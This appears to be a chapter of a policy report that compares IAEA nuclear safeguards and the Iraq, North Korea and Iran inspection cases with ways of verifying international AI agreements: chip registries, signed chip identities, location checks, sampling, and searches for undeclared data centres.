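A state can also take material and falsify the records, so that the books balance perfectly. Only a check on the right container will reveal this. Checking every container would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random. The agency's formula for how many is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of containers, d is how many of them are missing or falsified, β is the accepted chance of detecting none of those d, and n is the number to check. If inspectors check n of the N containers, each of the d containers has a 1 − n/N chance of going unchecked. The chance that all d go unchecked is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

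Suppose that a store has 200 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty eight of them to get a significant quantity. The inspectors accept a 10 percent chance of missing all eight:

- 0.1^(1/8) ≈ 0.75
- n = 200 × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 50

The formula gives 50.02, and the agency always rounds up, so its inspectors would check 51. The formula slightly overestimates the number needed, since with 50 checks the exact chance of missing all eight is about 9.5 percent.

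The share of containers to check does not depend on the size of the store. If 2,000 containers held 1 kg each and eight were empty, inspectors would still have to check a quarter of them, about 500. They can check far fewer if they accept a lower chance of picking a falsified item. The agency commonly plans for a chance of 90, 50 or 20 percent. In the store with 200 containers, a 50 percent chance takes 17 checks and a 20 percent chance takes only six. Either might deter a state that would lose a great deal if caught, but a determined state might take the risk.

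The state could also remove 100 grams from each of 80 containers. Six checks would then give a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the 80, but inspectors would need an instrument precise enough to detect that a tenth of the plutonium was gone. They therefore give most of the sampled containers a quick check and a few a more exact one. The basic formula assumes that checking a falsified container always reveals the falsification, so poor instruments lower the real chance of detection.

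### Seals, cameras and environmental samples

Inspectors use seals and cameras to avoid repeating all these measurements at every visit. Seals on containers and doors show whether anyone has opened them, and cameras record what moves in places such as fuel storage pools. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unexpected, the earlier measurements still hold. Many power reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings, and during that time inspectors can rely on a seal on the reactor core without seeing the fuel inside.

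Some equipment sends its data to the agency remotely. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved this for routine use at the power reactors of the United Arab Emirates. Remote transmission reduces inspectors' travel, but the data can leave the country only with the state's permission. Cameras in a declared store also cannot detect work in an undeclared building.

Environmental samples help inspectors detect undeclared work, because it is very hard to remove every particle of nuclear material from a building. Inspectors wipe surfaces in and around a plant with a cloth, and laboratories look for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The laboratories can measure the mix of isotopes in a single particle. If a state has declared that a plant enriches uranium to 5 percent and inspectors find particles enriched to 60 percent, the state has to explain where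 they came from. The explanation may be innocent, since second-hand equipment can carry particles from another country.

Inspectors still have to know which building to sample. The Additional Protocol also allows sampling across wide areas, which could in principle point to a hidden plant, but the Board must first approve the method and the agency must then consult the state.

### The yearly evaluation

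Throughout the year, a group of specialists at the agency assembles what it knows about each state. They compare three streams of information:

- What the state has declared.
- What inspectors have found, including the material balances and the laboratory results.
- Everything else, such as scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and information from other governments, which can include intelligence.

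Most of the information comes from the first two, and the third is useful mainly for finding contradictions. If a government declares no work on reprocessing while its chemists publish papers about it, the group can ask for an explanation or, under the Additional Protocol, request a visit to the laboratory.

The same specialists decide how much inspection a country needs. They list the technically plausible ways it could obtain a significant quantity, for example by diverting used fuel from a reactor and separating the plutonium in a secret plant. Then they estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The agency inspects most intensively where the route is short or the material is sensitive. The specialists do not consider whether the government wants a bomb. Officially rating a government's intentions would make it hard for inspectors to keep working with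 it.

By June 2025 the IAEA had used a standardised version of this method for 45 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol and a clean record. Nearly all could expect no more field visits than before. The agency calls this differentiating "without discrimination," because it assesses every country by the same rules.

Each year the agency reports its conclusions to the Board. The strongest is that all the nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities. The agency first reached this conclusion in 1999 and does so only where an Additional Protocol is in force, because it must have found no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. For 2025 it reached this conclusion for 75 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. Another 63 states had an Additional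 Protocol, but the agency was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material, so it concluded only that their declared material remained in peaceful activities. It concluded the same for 32 states without an Additional Protocol and drew no conclusion for 11 that still used the original small quantities protocol.

The IAEA acknowledges that even its strongest conclusion cannot give absolute assurance, so it aims for credible assurance. After nearly 30 years with the Additional Protocol, it gives that assurance about hidden activities for fewer than half of the states where it works.

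### Inspectors and money

The IAEA carried out almost 3,000 inspections and other field checks at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2025, according to Sada El-Balad. In 2024, the agency counted more than 3,000 at over 1,300 locations. That is about two visits per location each year, although some plants get many more and others none. The Antarctic Treaty states together inspect five or six stations in an average year. IAEA staff spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, including travel and rest, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

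The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) puts the number of inspectors at about 800. Split equally, the fieldwork would take each of them only about 18 days a year, so the figure probably includes analysts and technicians. According to the same article, the United States and China together owe 45 percent of the agency's annual budget, apparently about $250 million, which would make the whole budget about $550 million. That budget pays for the agency's work on reactor safety, medicine and farming as well as safeguards.

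Since the 1980s, the main Western contributors have resisted real increases in the budgets of UN bodies, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards has kept growing. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it soon received large payments. The United States and China were both behind on their contributions. Members that fall more than two years behind can lose their vote, but until then the agency can do little except ask for the money. An AI inspectorate would probably need the same two countries to fund much of its work, and it would have to spend most of its time inspecting them.

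## Iraq, North Korea and Iran: what inspection did when states cheated or refused

Iraq hid most of its nuclear programme from the IAEA's inspectors, North Korea filed a false declaration and then refused an inspection, and Iran has at different times hidden plants and shut inspectors out. The cases differ in who detected the breach, how quickly they did so, and how other governments responded.

### Iraq: secret work beside the inspected reactors

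Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly checked the uranium fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and never found any missing. But after Israel bombed one of the reactors in 1981, Iraq secretly began to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. It relied mainly on huge electromagnets, as the United States had for the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors could walk past the secret buildings at Tuwaitha, but the standard agreement gave them no routine right to enter.

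Inspectors gained that right only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council ordered it to open everything to them. A defector and American satellite images helped them work out where to look. In June 1991 they photographed a convoy of trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. They later learned that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also started a crash effort to make one bomb from the reactor fuel they had been checking. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons, and that this near miss drove governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol.

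In 2003 the IAEA's inspectors assessed Iraq again, and this time they were right. On 7 March the head of the agency told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States, which believed there was one, invaded two weeks later. American investigators then searched the country and concluded that Iraq had not revived its programme.

### North Korea: a false declaration and a refused inspection

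North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. That May it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single experiment in 1990.

Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. One form of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to at least three separations between 1989 and 1991. Inspectors therefore knew within months that the declaration was false, but they could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

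American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold waste from reprocessing, and samples from them might have shown how much North Korea had reprocessed. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. As Baker explains, the IAEA can report a state to the Security Council when it cannot verify that the state is complying, even without proof that the state has diverted material. The Board reported North Korea in April, and the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions.

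In 1994 the United States considered bombing Yongbyon, which could have started a war with Seoul in range of North Korean artillery, but it negotiated instead. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to confirm the freeze. Then, in October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, withdrew from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, about 14 years after inspectors had detected its false declaration.

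### Iran: from exposure to the 2015 deal

In 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wanted to overthrow the government, revealed Iran's hidden programme. Inspectors followed up the group's claims and found Iran in breach of its obligations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when it refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions.

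In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and restricted the number of centrifuges and the stock of uranium. Inspectors monitored the enrichment plants continuously and could visit the workshops that made the centrifuges. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this extra monitoring, together with the Additional Protocol in Iran, at €10.4 million a year. That is low compared with the agency's whole verification budget, which Baker puts at about $150 million for 2022.

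The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first kept to the limits, as the agency's reports confirmed, but complied less as the sanctions tightened. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops.

Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, where they saw Iran enrich uranium closer to weapons grade. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent by 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. This stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the agency counts as a significant quantity.

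Inspectors had also found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Israeli agents had stolen part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, which helped identify where to look. Iran did not explain the traces to the agency's satisfaction, and on 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

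### What inspectors can see in late 2026

The agency stopped its work in Iran when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors. Iran signed an agreement in Cairo that September on how they could return, then cancelled it in November after the Board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. That June the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war, and the IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but for the most part they have not.

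In the quarter before the Board met in November, inspectors saw only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. They did not get into the bombed sites or ten other facilities that the 2025 strikes had missed. By November the agency had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although it aims to detect any loss within one month.

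Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing started. The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether there is nuclear material inside, according to its latest report, of 13 November, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). If Iran had followed the current rule on design information, which it abandoned in 2021, the agency would already have the plans.

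Without access, the agency relies on commercial satellite images and informed guesses. It has seen vehicles come and go at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored some of its uranium enriched to 60 percent. It believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Satellite images cannot confirm the amount because they do not show what is inside a tunnel.

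In a note carried by the state broadcaster IRIB, Iran's mission in Vienna objected that the United States, as a member of the Board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found and might use it to plan more strikes. The fear is reasonable, because two members of the IAEA have bombed facilities under its safeguards, but the argument is also convenient for a government with uranium to hide. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

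An AI agreement could face the same objection, because an attacker could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets. Baker, writing two years before the strikes on Iran, expected governments to accept this risk. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear power facilities are, he reasoned, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Declaring the largest data centres reveals little, because anyone with satellite images can already find them. Declaring smaller or military sites would be riskier for their owners.

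### Who found the hidden sites

| Breach | Who found it | How long it took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret enrichment | Inspectors, after a war, with help from a defector and American intelligence | About nine years | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | Inspectors, through samples at a declared plant | One to three years after the separations | An eight-year freeze, then a bomb |
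| Iran's secret programme | An exile group; inspectors confirmed it | Several years | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
| Iran's uranium at undeclared places | Inspectors, with leads from stolen documents | Probably more than 15 years | A finding of non-compliance, then a referral to the Security Council |

Only North Korea's breach was discovered mainly through routine inspection, and that was because the evidence was inside a plant it had declared. This fits Baker's conclusion that the older safeguards system worked at declared sites but repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. He considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding secret sites, even with the Additional Protocol. The IAEA has no spies, and Baker found no sign that it has its own comprehensive method of searching for such sites.

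Even when intelligence agencies find the sites, inspectors may still be needed to convince other countries. Baker suggests that a government's accusation carries little weight abroad because its methods are secret and it may be biased, whereas the IAEA can investigate and publish what it finds. The 2003 Iraq war supports this, since American intelligence was wrong about the nuclear programme and inspectors who could visit the suspected buildings were right.

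For AI, Baker recommends that governments set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can expand later. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The recommendation is sensible, but the nuclear systems took time to grow stronger and usually did so only after an alarming event. The Board approved the Additional Protocol six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme. If an AI inspectorate covered only declared data centres until someone discovered a hidden one, the work at the hidden site could already be complete.

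### Accurate findings, little enforcement

The IAEA can report a breach but has few ways to punish one. Under the standard agreement, it can cut off its own assistance, ask for equipment back and suspend a state's membership rights. Baker doubts these measures would deter a state that wants a bomb. Anything stronger depends on the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto.

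The IAEA Board has reported Iran to the Security Council twice. In 2006 the Council's five permanent members agreed that Iran should stop enriching uranium, and sanctions followed within the year. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran again, but Russia and China voted against, and action by the Council is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The vote came 15 months after the Board found Iran in non-compliance. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) lists three times that the Board put off the referral. Inspectors did their part in both cases, but the great powers agreed with each other only in 2006.

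Relying on the Security Council would be a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear material, because the two countries that matter most for AI, the United States and China, both have vetoes. An AI inspectorate that could only report to the Council would have no means of acting against either of them. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil 2024) draws a similar lesson from chemical weapons. After inspectors established that Syria had used them, their organisation suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Council.

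The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the IAEA had access and credibility, and that hardly anyone doubted its main findings about Iran, but that this did not prevent the bombing in June 2025. He supports an IAEA for AI and thinks chip supply chains would be easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But governments that know the facts still have to work out what to do when a country decides it would be safer breaking the rules.

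Brundage also points to a "last mile" that inspectors struggle to cover. They could measure Iran's uranium but not establish whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether they had. He expects similar gaps in AI. Inspectors could probably track the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest, and they might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed research.

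It would be unfair to blame inspectors for the strikes, because accurate reports do not restrain a government that has made up its mind, though they can reassure one that is open to persuasion. The United States left the 2015 deal while inspectors were still confirming that Iran complied, and Brundage himself thinks it plausible that there would have been no crisis in 2025 if the deal had survived. The United States also invaded Iraq in 2003 despite the inspectors' findings.

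### What inspection achieved

Judging inspection by these three cases alone makes it look worse than it is. Most states have never given the IAEA cause for serious alarm, and each year it gives dozens of them its strongest assurance, which leaves their neighbours with less reason to want bombs. It is hard to say how much inspectors contributed to this record, since many of these states would not have built a bomb anyway.

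The difficult cases also included delays to weapons programs. North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon during the eight years that inspectors watched the freeze. Under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed about a year to make a weapon, and more than two decades after the exile group's revelations it still has no known bomb. Sanctions, sabotage and fear of attack contributed to that, but governments could not have negotiated either deal without a way to check compliance.

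The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, took effect in 1975 without inspectors or any other formal means of verification. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union, which had joined, ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned its true extent only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Inspectors might have missed some of the programme, because laboratories are easier to hide than enrichment plants, but they are less likely to have missed all of it for so long.

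Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, including safeguards with an Additional Protocol. But he knows of at most a few serious attempts to evade them, and nobody knows how many attempts went undetected. States also choose whether to accept the protocol, so a state that plans to cheat can decline it or stop applying it, as Iran did.

Delay may matter more for AI than a perfect inspection record. Wasil argues that an AI agreement would only have to last long enough for researchers to learn how to build and control very capable systems safely. An inspection system that eventually broke down could still have served its purpose if it lasted that long and governments had time to respond to the breakdown.

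### How much warning governments would get

North Korea tested its first bomb nearly four years after it expelled the inspectors, which gave other countries time to respond, though they used it badly. The warning could be shorter in a case like Iran's, where the 60 percent uranium needed only a little more enrichment to reach weapons grade. Baker cites critics who think modern centrifuges have already made the agency's inspection intervals too long.

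Brundage suggests that the equivalent time for AI could be months for the most dangerous activities, or as little as hours or seconds for some particular change to a system, and that nobody knows yet. Training runs, at least, allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a government expels inspectors from a data centre the size of New Carlisle, with the computing power of 700,000 H100s, and that the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed as before:

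- A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about four days.
- A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take three weeks.
- A run ten times larger than Grok 4's would take about seven months.

The IAEA's Board took more than twice as long as the longest of these runs just to report its finding on Iran to the Security Council. Monthly inspections, which are frequent by nuclear standards, could miss the first two runs. A state could also shorten the third by using several sites at once.

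The 2015 deal increased the time Iran would need to build a bomb by limiting its centrifuges and uranium. Governments could try limiting chips in the same way, but the limits would have to be far below what the largest companies already own. A 10^26 FLOP training run takes about 2.9 million H100-days. To guarantee a year's warning of such a run, a state could keep no more than about 7,900 H100s. OpenAI alone had more than 200 times that much compute at the end of 2025. For a run ten times the size of Grok 4's, the limit would be roughly 400,000 H100s.

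After finishing a training run, the state would still have to test the model and put it to use before it could cause a disaster, and a rival might respond in the meantime. But governments would need to agree on their response before the inspectors left, rather than start debating it afterwards, as they did with North Korea and Iran.

The damage would also be harder to undo. If inspectors return to Isfahan, they can dig out the remaining uranium, weigh it and work out how much is missing. After a secret training run, however, they may find every chip still in the data centre and have no way of knowing how many copies of the model exist.

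## Counting AI chips the way inspectors count uranium

Before inspectors can check what AI chips are computing, they have to know where the chips are. In some ways chips are easier to count than uranium. Each one is a separate item with its own serial number, so a data centre's records should match the chips on site exactly. But chips are also small, expensive and useful to almost anyone, and companies have already sold millions without tracking where they all went.

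### A registry that starts at the factory

TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced AI processors, so the simplest plan is to register each chip there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Inspectors at a few plants could record almost every new chip. They could also compare TSMC's output with the memory makers' sales, much as the IAEA compares one country's exports with another's imports.

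Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, set out who would report what. Chipmakers would report how many chips they produce, their specifications and who buys them. After that, each holder would report where its chips are, who owns them and what they are for. Suppliers of chipmaking equipment would report too, so that nobody could quietly equip a secret factory. Inspectors could then work out how many chips a site ought to have:

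Expected stock = opening stock + deliveries − removals − scrapped chips

Nobody runs a registry like this today, but a similar calculation helped draw attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia suspended shipments after Megaspeed refused to let it open certain boxes at one site, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, though it was still investigating. A supplier can stop selling to a customer that refuses an inspection, but only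 an inspectorate with a legal right of access could insist on opening the boxes.

Huang also conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies, some of which resell the servers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as placing the leak "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". A registry would have to record each of these sales and penalise any owner who failed to report one.

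### Telling a real chip from a dummy

Inspectors who only read serial numbers are easy to fool. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers made by Supermicro to China. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse in Southeast Asia with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from the real servers to the dummies. According to the prosecutors, the dummies later fooled auditors from the US Department of Commerce (Fortune, 2026).

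Secret keys built into a chip identify it more reliably than a sticker does. Nvidia fuses such keys into each H100 during manufacture. An inspector can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key, and then check the signature against the registry. An empty box could not produce this signature. A cheat could connect the box to the real chip in another country and relay the number to it, but the signature would take longer to come back.

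The delay can also show roughly where a chip is without anyone visiting it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Guangzhou would take at least 17 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in five, the chip is within 750 km of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of hardware controls, cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

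This method works better for catching smugglers than for policing a government. It can show which region a chip is in, but not which building. It also needs a network connection, and governments keep some of their most sensitive computers offline. An inspectorate could treat a chip's failure to respond as a reason to visit, but it would need permission. Both sides would also have to trust the keys. China might suspect that an American company had kept copies of them, or that the same system could shut its chips down, which some export-control proposals would allow. The United States would have similar doubts about chips designed by Huawei.

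Congress may soon require location checks for advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department introduce them and make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act is meant to enforce export controls, but a treaty could later use the same location checks.

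### How many chips to check

Suppose that a data centre declares 100,000 chips and some of them are missing. The IAEA's sampling formula gives the number of random checks that inspectors need for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap:

- If 1,000 are missing: 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300 checks
- If 100 are missing: 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) ≈ 2,950 checks
- If 10 are missing: 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 25,900 checks

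Small thefts are hard to find, but they matter less. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days, so 100 stolen H100s would need almost 80 years to finish it and 1,000 would need eight. To finish it in 100 days, a state would have to take 1 percent of the chips from each of 29 data centres of this size.

That would be easy to detect, because the number of checks needed depends almost entirely on the share of chips that is missing. If inspectors checked 300 chips at random from the 2.9 million in the 29 data centres, they would again have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the same 29,000 chips were missing from a declared world stock of 20 million, inspectors would need about 2,070 checks for the same chance. The IAEA already makes almost 3,000 inspections and other field visits a year.

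These figures assume that a check always exposes a missing chip, but the Supermicro case shows that checking stickers may not. They also assume that chips go missing one at a time. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, and someone who steals the whole server takes them all, so inspectors would learn little by checking more than one chip per server. They should spread their 300 checks over 300 servers. They would also need to see the remains of scrapped chips, or an owner could report stolen ones as broken.

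If every chip can sign its reports, inspectors can check all 100,000 chips remotely and save their visits for verifying that the reports are genuine. Nuclear inspectors cannot do this, because a drum of uranium cannot report its contents.

Seals would probably be less useful in data centres than in nuclear plants, because technicians often open racks to replace failed parts, while a reactor core can stay shut for 18 months. Cameras would work better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that most data centres already have them for security, and that they could show whether anyone removes chips or interferes with the monitoring equipment. It also suggests checking that new data centres have no hidden rooms, just as IAEA inspectors check a finished nuclear plant against its plans.

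### Which measures are ready

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI equivalent of each, both for model development and for compute. It then considers how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need many governments to cooperate, who would want to use it, and whether it could start within a year. The paper discusses three of them in detail.

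An open-source database gets the highest rating for feasibility. The IAEA's version searches the web twice a day for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear technology, and analysts confirm or discard what it finds. Researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company. Epoch AI's public data on chip owners and data centres already covers part of what such a database would track.

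Krawec rates voluntary reporting as medium. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for instance about trade in uranium concentrate. AI companies already publish documents on the abilities and risks of new models, and could add summaries of their compute use or the results of outside audits. But they can stop reporting whenever a disclosure becomes awkward.

Hardware inventories are confidential lists of every chip and server at a site. They would be by far the most useful of the three tools for counting chips, but they get the lowest rating because the ratings measure how soon each tool could start. Inventories need a central body with the power to demand them, and no such body exists. Tools that need nobody's consent could start sooner, but they are unlikely to reveal what an owner wants to hide.

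Ansari is more optimistic about registries because his review asks mainly whether engineers could build them. It sorts 20 hardware measures into four levels of readiness, with some measures at more than one level. These are some of them:

| Readiness | Measures |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection, power monitoring for large clusters, cloud companies' billing records, analysis of customs data |
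| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registry, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Chips that count their own operations, tamper-resistant location hardware, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Ansari finds that the measures a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. Chip counters, for instance, might take 18 months to four years to develop, and it might be another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors and registries.

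He also argues that treaty hardware has to be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's seals, but not tamper-proof. A government with a good laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, and inspectors could find traces by dissecting a sample. A back door added during design or manufacture is more dangerous because every chip in the production run would have it.

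### The chips already sold

A registry that opened tomorrow would miss every chip already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, measured in H100-equivalents. The data centres Epoch AI has located house only about 15 percent of these chips, but it has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder. The roughly one million chips left untraced would be enough for 34 simultaneous runs using 29,000 chips each.

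Smugglers have taken some of these chips to China. Epoch AI puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of all the compute in China. Earlier estimates were somewhat lower, including one from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

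Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI guessed that between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling has come to light, with a central guess of 25 percent, based partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave an estimate of 530,000. A second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much they sell, was about 700,000. The two roughly agree, which is reassuring, but the range is still very wide. At Iran's declared enrichment plants, by contrast, IAEA inspectors had verified nearly all of the highly enriched uranium.

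The smuggling figures show that chips are very hard to count once authorities lose track of them. No registry existed, so the figures are not evidence that one would fail. Governments could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, similar to the clause modelled on Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, and treat any undeclared chips found later as a violation.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

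If a registry covered every chip, a hidden data centre would have no chips to run. Until then, inspectors would have to search for hidden data centres, and their success would depend mostly on how large the data centres were.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Prospects of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Very large cooling and power equipment | Good; hard to hide even on purpose |
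| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Mostly good, unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

Cooling equipment reveals the larger sites. A building with 10,000 H100s might cover only 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower is unusual on a building that small: 3 percent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have one. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

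Data centres above 10 megawatts are also few enough for inspectors to visit. One estimate is that there are between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though it probably misses some, especially in China. The IAEA checks more than 1,400 locations a year. But there may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

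Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, and a government could power a data centre without using the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 H100s.

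Deliberate hiding makes detection much less likely. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 29,000 in the example. Some writers worry about undersea data centres, which would be hard to spot with infrared cameras and hard to inspect in person. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), researchers had not seriously studied how easy these would be to detect, and it remained unclear whether anyone could build one big enough to train a frontier model.

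The remaining sources of evidence are paperwork and people. Suppliers keep records of the transformers, chillers, cables and chips that a data centre needs, and the people who build and run it could report it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any fine that results from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards might expose a smuggling company, but they are less likely to tempt an engineer on a secret government project, who could face prison or worse. Still, the first news of Iran's nuclear programme did come from exiles.

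### How far the uranium comparison holds

The first objection to treating chips like uranium is that people use chips so widely. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of nuclear fission in world politics is the bomb. Uranium has civilian uses too, but enriching it for a weapon leaves physical traces, while a chip shows no sign of what it has been used to train. Inspectors would therefore learn less from counting chips than from counting uranium, and would need other methods to find out what the chips had computed.

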